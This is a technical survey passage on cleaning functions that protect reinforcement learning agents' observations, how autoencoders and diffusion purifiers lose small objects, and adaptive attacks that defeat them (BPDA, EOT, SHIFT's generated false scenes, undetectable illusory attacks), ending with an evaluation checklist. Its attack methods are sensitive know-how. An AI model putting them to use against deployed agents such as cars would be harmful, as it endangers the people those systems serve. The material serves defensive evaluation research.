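Suppose a ball covers two pixels of an 84×84 frame and is 0.6 brighter than the background, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing it adds 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the squared error. Dividing by the frame's 7,056 pixels gives a mean squared error of about 0.0001. An error of 0.01 in every pixel, or 1% of the brightness range, gives the same figure, even though nobody would notice it and losing the ball makes the game unplayable.

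The error can also be large when the frame has lost no information about the game. Brightening the whole frame by 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, a hundred times larger, but the ball still stands out by 0.6. A policy might respond badly to the unfamiliar brightness, but nothing is lost as long as no pixel reaches the maximum.

Training on this error has the same weakness. *Dreaming* (2020) reports that autoencoders in model-based reinforcement learning often fail to place small or thin objects correctly.

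### Small objects in learned codes

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured this across 22 games. They used the games' source code to find which bytes of memory hold the score, the player's position, the ball's position and so on. They then trained encoders to turn each frame into 256 numbers, froze them, and trained linear classifiers to read each variable from the code. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, on frames that a random player generated:

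| Encoder | Small objects | Player | Score, clock and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Untrained network | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Prediction of the next frame's pixels | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| ST-DIM | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

For small objects, the variational autoencoder did no better than a network with random weights. ST-DIM, which Anand and colleagues introduced, learns to recognise which frames and small patches follow one another. They think it does better because missing a few pixels adds very little to a pixel-based model's loss, whereas ST-DIM's loss depends on every patch. A low score doesn't prove that the code lost the object, because a policy network could use information that a linear classifier can't extract.

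Scores from agents that play using a learned compression of each frame are more direct evidence. The IRIS agent in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) compresses each 64×64 colour frame into 16 tokens, each chosen from 512 possibilities, for a total of 144 bits. Its policy sees only the rebuilt frames, both in training and in play, so it is like a policy retrained on the output of a cleaning function. In the game Alien, the autoencoder often erases the player, switches colours and misplaces rewards. With 64 tokens per frame, the autoencoder draws all of these correctly.

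*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) compared IRIS with DIAMOND, an agent trained inside a diffusion model that generates pixels directly. In IRIS's frames for Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward and back again from one frame to the next. In its frames for Road Runner, the small blue dots the player collects appeared inconsistently. These errors covered only a few pixels, and DIAMOND's frames did not contain them.

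| Game | IRIS, 16 tokens | IRIS, 64 tokens | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 420 | 570 | 744 |
| Asterix | 854 | 1,890 | 3,699 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 283 | 20 |
| Breakout | 84 | not given | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | not given | 20,673 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | not given | 4,702 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | not given | 288 |

In the IRIS paper, more tokens helped in all three games where they were tested. DIAMOND did much better than IRIS in Asterix and Road Runner but much worse in Battle Zone and Demon Attack, so sharper detail does not guarantee a higher score. Both comparisons also change the simulated world in which the agent learns, so we can't tell from them how much of each difference comes from what the policy sees during play.

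Later work finds similar losses in newer models. In one test video from *IntPhys 2* (2025), the video model Cosmos stopped reconstructing a ball after a few frames, although the ball was still visible in the original. The paper speculates that the ball's small size was the cause. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) studies objects that have gone out of sight, which matters for cleaning functions that rely on history. A large model trained to fill in missing video kept track of a hidden ball 32 pixels wide for about 0.3 seconds. It retained a 16-pixel ball only weakly, and smaller balls not at all.

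Giving the autoencoder access to history can also compensate for a small code. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) gives it the preceding frames and actions, so the code only has to describe what has changed. In the worst 1% of reconstructed frames, this autoencoder lost little with four tokens, while IRIS produced poor images with 16.

### The erased ball

Ohashi and colleagues worried that DQWAE's autoencoder might remove useful details along with the noise. They gave the trained agent a Breakout image in which the ball was approaching the paddle. The agent assigned fairly high values to doing nothing, firing and moving left, and a lower value to moving right, which could have made it miss the ball. When they erased the ball's pixels, the action values fell sharply and the agent's choice of action got worse.

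The two images differed only in the ball, so the shared encoder must have passed on some trace of it. This one test doesn't show how often the ball survives in other frames, such as those where it is among the bricks or the image is under attack. An encoder that kept the ball in half of all frames would pass a single test half the time. If the ball survived in all of 59 randomly chosen frames, the tester could be 95% confident that it survives in at least 95% of frames. To be equally confident that it survives in at least 99%, the tester would need about 300 frames without a failure.

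Erasing the ball also tests only whether the encoder registers that the ball is there. To test whether the encoder keeps the ball's position, one would move the ball to another legal place and check that the action values change as they should.

### A test procedure

The simplest measurement is the clean return with and without the cleaning function. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had finished Atari agents play on frames that an autoencoder had rebuilt from a code of 100 numbers. They trained each autoencoder on 10,000 frames and averaged the scores over 20 runs:

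| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames from a plain variational autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames from one with a weighted pixel error | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Frames from one with a weighted error and matched outputs | 14 | 109 | 31 |

With the plain autoencoder, the Pong agent went from winning comfortably to losing. Rupprecht and colleagues say this happened because the ball is so small that the autoencoder mostly ignored it.

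A drop in return doesn't show where the damage occurs, so the tester can compare π(s) with π(g(s)) at many clean states and count how often the actions agree. The agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own because some changes of action don't matter. In Pong, for example, many actions are equally good while the ball is moving away. A policy that changes its action in 2% of frames might lose nothing or every point, depending on which frames change.

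It is more informative to measure the value lost at each state:

loss(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(g(s)))

If Q is the exact optimal value, the expected discounted sum of these losses along the defended agent's path equals the gap between its expected return and an optimal agent's. The tester should therefore include states that the defended agent visits, because its mistakes may lead it to states the original agent never reached.

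An average loss can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one cleaning function causes a loss of 0.05 at every state, and another causes no loss at 99% of states and a loss of 5 at the rest. Both average 0.05, but over the worst 1% of states the first still averages 0.05 while the second averages 5. If a loss of 5 means hitting a pedestrian, the owner needs to know the average over the worst states. Q-values from a trained network are estimates, so the tester should reset the simulator to each of the worst states and repeatedly play out the actions chosen with and without cleaning.

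Deletion tests then show which objects the function loses. In each of several hundred random frames, the tester erases or moves a known object and records how much the action values change, with and without cleaning. If moving the ball changes a value by 2 on raw frames but by only 0.1 after cleaning, the function has probably removed most of the ball's signal. The tester also alters a background patch of the same size as a baseline. In 22 Atari games, the tester can find objects automatically using the memory locations that Anand and colleagues published.

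These tests still can't distinguish lost information from unfamiliarity, since a policy trained on raw frames may respond badly to a cleaned frame that contains everything it needs. Training a new policy on cleaned frames separates the two. Suppose the original policy scores 20 on raw frames and 5 on cleaned ones, and a policy trained on cleaned frames scores 18. Unfamiliarity then accounts for about 13 points of the loss, and missing information for at most about 2. The tester should also train a new policy on raw frames for the same number of steps, so that the comparison is fair. A low score from the policy trained on cleaned frames is weaker evidence than a high one, because longer training might still raise it.

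Results in earlier sections allow part of this comparison. The KAIST group's codebook lowered the clean return on Ant by 30% even though the policy had trained on quantised states, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain that loss. Gleave and colleagues did not retrain the masked runner, so the share of its loss due to unfamiliar inputs remains unknown.

### Weighting the reconstruction by what matters

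The last two rows of the Rupprecht table show two remedies. The first multiplies the squared error at each pixel by that pixel's share of the policy's gradient, so pixels that strongly affect the action count for more. In the two-pixel example, suppose half of the total gradient falls on the ball. Erasing the ball then gives a weighted error of 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18, while a 1% brightness change everywhere still gives 0.0001. Erasing the ball now produces 1,800 times as much error as the brightness change, whereas the two were equal before the weighting.

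This weighting raised the Pong score from −8 to 4. Rupprecht and colleagues then penalised any difference between the agent's outputs on the original and rebuilt frames, which brought the score back to 14. The two changes recovered very little in Q\*bert. Sun, Gao and Weng's denoiser, which also preserves the policy's value estimates, kept nearly all of the clean return in their three games.

A weighting based on the policy can undervalue details that the policy wrongly ignores. Rupprecht and colleagues found that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. An autoencoder weighted by that agent's gradient would put little weight on preserving the oxygen meter, which a better policy might later need. Matching the policy's outputs could also preserve an adversary's changes, because the policy responds strongly to them. Rupprecht and colleagues built their autoencoder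 to study agents and did not test it under attack.

Other methods weight whole objects instead of single pixels. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) combines the policy's gradient with an image segmentation model, so all of an object's pixels share its importance. *TaskSense* (2026) rebuilds only the parts of the image that an attention mechanism selects. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) warns that if the training target leaves out a relevant object, the encoder can learn to drop it. It therefore trains a second predictor of relevance and ignores the error at pixels where that predictor suggests the target has wrongly left something out.

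Zhang, McAllister and colleagues avoid reconstruction. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), trains an encoder so that the distance between two codes matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes. On simulated robots with plain backgrounds, a method based on reconstruction generally did best, but DBC did substantially better when natural videos played in the background. In a driving simulator, an agent trained with DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels.

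Like DQWAE, DBC produces no cleaned image that an existing policy could use, so the owner has to train a new policy. The information DBC preserves also depends on the reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues found that an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running, but they expect it to ignore objects that a robot would later need to pick up.

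## Attacking the cleaning function and the policy together

Clean returns and deletion tests show what a cleaning function loses when nobody attacks. To measure its protection, the tester has to attack the defended agent, a = π(g(s̃)), as one system. An attacker who considers only π looks for changes that mislead it, but g alters those changes before they reach π.

Suppose a policy's output rises by 3 for each unit added to its first input and by 4 for each unit added to its second, and the cleaning function discards the second input. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 who ignores the cleaning function adds (0.6, 0.8), which would move the output by 5 without cleaning. With cleaning, the output moves by only 1.8, so a tester might conclude that cleaning removes 64% of the damage. But an attacker who knows about the cleaning function puts the whole budget on the first input and moves the output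 by 3, so cleaning really removes only 40%.

### The record in image classification

Researchers first found this problem in image classifiers. *MagNet* (2017) passes each image through an autoencoder and rejects those it reconstructs badly. On handwritten digits, it kept more than 99% accuracy against all but one of the attacks tested. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders and searched for images that would fool them. They then tried these images on a MagNet whose autoencoders they had never seen, and fooled it 99% of the time on digits and 100% on small colour photographs. The changes to the images were 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

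They also broke APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generative network, by including that network in the attack. The attack made cleaning increase the images' average distance from the originals, from 4.3 before cleaning to 5.8 after.

Most attacks follow a gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in each input. Some cleaning functions hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Rounding has no useful gradient, a random function gives a different one each time, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine then-recent defences relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partly.

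If a cleaning function has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real function forwards but calculates the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced it. When cleaning changes the image only slightly, the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), defeated bit-depth reduction, the same kind of rounding as in the robot and Atari experiments. If the cleaning function is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). PixelDefend, which replaces each image with a more probable one nearby, had a claimed accuracy of 46% under attack, but BPDA reduced it to 9%.

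By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with an attack designed for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen such defences and lowered the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. One was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. Its accuracy was 35% under an attack that ignored the randomness, and 15% when the attacker averaged the gradient over 40 random masks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

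### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

Diffusion cleaning has also looked weaker as attacks have improved. DiffPure adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 images was 70.64% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, which *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered to 46.88%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned whether standard attacks were suitable for testing these defences, since many had been designed for adversarially trained networks.

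Computing an exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. *ADBM* (2024) avoids this by recomputing intermediate results as needed, and describes the computation required as heavy but worthwhile. BPDA needs less computation but is less reliable here. It treats the purifier's output as equal to its input, which gives a poor gradient because diffusion models alter even clean images substantially, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found. A diffusion defence that withstands BPDA may therefore still be weak. *FlowPure* (2025) tested several purifiers with exact gradients and judged none of them viable in practice against a fully informed attacker.

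The DiffBreak attack makes smooth changes over large areas, which look more like natural variation than speckle does. Under this attack, *TARO* (2026) measured 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers, though its own purifier did much better.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, give a more favourable result for an agent that reads web pages. The agent has to pick the requested product from five photographs, and the attacker alters one photograph within an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 60 pages, and the accuracy lost on a separate set of clean pages:

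| Cleaning function | Lost without an attack | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The two diffusion settings score almost the same against an unaware attacker, but differ by 23 points against an aware one. The usual test, which uses an unaware attacker, would therefore have led an owner to choose the weaker setting. Lin and colleagues warn that the diffusion figures are upper bounds, because a better attack might lower them further.

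### False scenes instead of noise

All of these attacks alter a real image. Sun and colleagues argue that this limitation explains the success of reinforcement learning agents with diffusion cleaning more than the quality of the defences does. Noise within a norm bound can barely change what an image means, so the true scene is still the obvious interpretation.

This argument holds for the Pong ball, because making it appear elsewhere would take a change of more than 0.25 per pixel, and a budget of 15/255 allows only 0.06. But if an object is only 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, a change of just over 0.05 is enough. Norm-bounded noise could therefore hide a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

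Their attack, SHIFT, generates a new frame instead of disturbing the old one. Sun and colleagues define its aims using the set of valid states, which are the states that some policy could reach in the real environment:

- A realistic state lies within a small ℓ2 distance of a valid state.
- A semantics-changing state has a nearest valid state other than the true one.
- A history-aligned state has a nearest valid state that could follow the agent's last few observations.
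- A sequence of observations is trajectory-faithful if it stays close to the sequence of true states.

A state can be semantics-changing without affecting the best action, for example if only a digit of the score changes. SHIFT therefore steers a diffusion model, trained on ordinary play, towards frames that make the agent choose an action of low value in the true state. A separate autoencoder keeps the frames realistic.

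The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O works from the true history and changes details, for example by removing the pedestrians from a crossing. SHIFT-I works from what the agent has already been shown and builds an imaginary episode, for example one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

Nobody can compute these definitions exactly, because the full set of valid states is unknown, so Sun and colleagues use substitutes. They measure realism by the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In Freeway, this error was about 1.0 for SHIFT and at least 3.5 for norm-bounded attacks. SHIFT minimises the same error while generating its frames, so a separately trained detector would be a fairer test.

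### Returns under SHIFT

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. DP-DQN and DMBP clean observations with diffusion models, while SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN are robustly trained policies without a cleaning function. In each cell, the average return under SHIFT-O comes first and the return under SHIFT-I second, with an attack at every step:

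| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75 | 40.3 | 680 | 13,500 |
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 3 / 0 | 480 / 0 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | −300 / −310 | 5.2 / 5.1 | 6 / 0 | 120 / 0 |
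| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | −335 / −336 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 12 / 0 | 1,100 / 260 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 15 / 0 | 220 / 0 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 | 20 / 0 | 240 / 0 |

DP-DQN scored above 19 in Pong under every norm-bounded attack in its own tests, but −20.6 here. In Freeway, an agent that ignores the screen and always moves forward earns about 21, so the scores of around 20 are weaker than they look. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN scored lower than such an agent would.

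Diffusion cleaning still reduced the damage from SHIFT-O in AirSim and Doom. But the Doom figures are uncertain, because DP-DQN's return of −116 has a standard deviation of 173 over ten runs.

In Freeway, Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with other attacks on DP-DQN:

| Attack | Return | Steps on which the action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
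| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O but did much less harm, presumably because SHIFT-O aims for costly mistakes.

The results also hold for a policy trained by PPO instead of Q-learning. With DMBP cleaning its observations, a PPO agent playing Pong scored 20.8 under projected gradient descent at 1/255, −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I. It scored a perfect 21 without an attack, so the cleaning function was working as intended.

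The attacker can also attack only at important steps, where the best and worst actions differ most in value. SHIFT-O lowered DMBP's Pong score from 21 to −0.6 even when limited to 15% of steps. Sun and colleagues report similar tests for SHIFT-I, but the limit is less restrictive there. SHIFT-I keeps showing generated frames between its targeted attacks to keep the imaginary episode consistent, so the agent never gets a true frame.

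### Why the cleaning function has nothing to correct

An ideal cleaning function leaves every valid observation unchanged, so the agent loses no return when nobody attacks. If the false frame is itself valid, the function leaves it unchanged too, so g(s̃) = s̃ and the policy acts on the false scene.

Athalye and colleagues made the same point about Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one its generator can produce. They found misleading images that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence was imperfect and altered even these images, which limited the practical attack to a 45% success rate, but such imperfections are not a reliable source of security.

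Cleaning can fail in this way even when the false image is far from perfect. Lin and colleagues tested a purifier called SSNI, which estimates how much noise to use for each image. When they made smooth changes to photographs, its estimate rose by only about 1%. A fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount as SSNI kept accuracy 18 points higher under attack.

The defender can also check the current observation against the history. An empty crossing is suspicious if a pedestrian was on it a moment ago. SHIFT-O can create such inconsistencies, while SHIFT-I avoids them by falsifying the history too. But SHIFT-I's false observations drift far from reality, so a single trustworthy frame would expose the attack. Sun and colleagues say that no existing attack fully achieves semantic change, history alignment and trajectory faithfulness together.

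The experiments do not show how much history helps. When SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps in Freeway, DMBP had mostly true frames in its history and scored 31.0, compared with 19.6 for the undefended agent. But some of that gain may have come from removing flaws in SHIFT's frames, and SA-DQN scored 27.6 without a cleaning function.

Sun and Zheng, two of SHIFT's creators, have since returned to defence. In November 2026, they and Venkatesh tested agents that track a set of possible states. Their threat model excludes SHIFT and covers only attacks that stay within ε of the true state. Their guarantee would not hold against a larger alteration, which could make the agent rule out its true position, as happened to the robot in the corridor.

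### What the attacker has to control

For SHIFT, Sun and colleagues make the strong assumption that the attacker has a clean copy of the environment and access to the agent's policy, every defence in use and the true state at each step. The attacker must also replace the whole image before the agent acts.

An attacker who has taken over a camera, its driver software or the link to a remote operator could meet most of these conditions, because they can read the true frame and replace all of it. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign can do neither. An attacker who controls the car's main computer has little need to deceive the policy, because they can send commands to the brakes directly.

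An attacker may not need to know the exact defence. Carlini and Wagner knew the classifier that MagNet protected, but they beat MagNet's autoencoders using only copies they had trained themselves. The published algorithm for the SHIFT attack uses the policy and its action values but not the cleaning function, although Sun and colleagues adjusted the attack's strength for different games and defences. An attack computed through the cleaning function as well might do more damage.

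Speed is a tighter limit. SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame on a high-end graphics card from 2020, while a camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds for each. The attack as published is too slow for that camera, though faster hardware or a smaller model might make it fast enough.

DMBP and DP-DQN were both tested against bounded disturbances, so SHIFT also does not refute their original claims. But SHIFT's results show that an owner should not assume the published results hold against an attacker who can replace the image.

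### Attacks that leave the statistics unchanged

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, go further and ask whether an attack can be impossible to detect from the agent's observations and actions, however long it watches. They limit how much the attack changes the probability distribution over histories of observations and actions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence is zero, they call the attack a perfect illusory attack, and no statistical test on the agent's history can detect it better than guessing.

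The paper's example has one decision and two starting states. State A occurs a third of the time and state B two thirds. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the agent's average return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable. The illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The agent still sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack. Its average return is 1/6, so the illusory attack does slightly less damage than the ordinary one.

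The example also shows why no cleaning function can help under attack without doing harm when there is no attack. The published returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 0.5 for the right action in B, and nothing for a wrong one. A cleaning function that swaps the two states raises the agent's return under the illusory attack from 1/6 to 5/6, but lowers it from 1 to 0 without an attack. The observations have the same probabilities in both cases, so the cleaning function cannot detect the attack from them.

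Exact illusions need some randomness in the environment to conceal them, and Sun and colleagues say the method does not scale to images. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough, and call for hardware and system-level protection as well as better anomaly detectors. For example, a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control would provide information that no processing of the first sensor's output can recover.

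### A checklist for a credible evaluation

1. Fix the defence and its settings, then attack the whole chain from observation to action. Tramèr and colleagues treat attacks that ignore the defence as a sanity check and advise putting those results in an appendix. Use one setting of the cleaning function for all attacks, since a real defender won't know which one is coming.

2. Test several budgets, including some well above the one the defence assumes. The best attack should never do less damage as its budget grows. With an unlimited budget, an adversary can show the same frame at every step, so the return should fall at least as low as it would for an agent stuck on the worst such frame. If it stays higher, the attack is not working properly.

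3. Retrain the attackers against the finished defence. With the defended agent frozen, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker chooses false observations and earns the negative of the agent's reward. If the agent uses history, the attacker needs access to what the agent remembers. The masked runner's 99% win rate came from an adversary that never had this chance to adapt.

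4. Keep the old attacks in the comparison. If the return clearly rises under the "adaptive" attack, as in many of Xiong and colleagues' tests, the attack needs more work.

5. Average gradients over the defence's random draws, and replace steps that have no gradient with a smooth approximation. For diffusion models, compute exact gradients where possible. Run the attack for longer until the result stops changing. Lin and colleagues check this by extending theirs from 60 steps to 180.

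6. Look for signs of hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five, including random search succeeding where gradients fail, and single-step attacks beating repeated ones. A defence can show none of the five and still hide its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out. Attackers that learn by trial and error, without gradients, are a useful cross-check.

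7. Include at least one attack that changes the scene, such as SHIFT, or state plainly that the defence does not cover such attacks.

8. Report returns over whole episodes, with their spread, and not just how often the action changes. Choose the worst attack on one set of episodes and measure it on fresh ones, so that a lucky run doesn't decide the result. Beside the attacked return, give the clean return at the same settings, the return of a cheap alternative such as rounding, and the return of an agent that ignores its observations.
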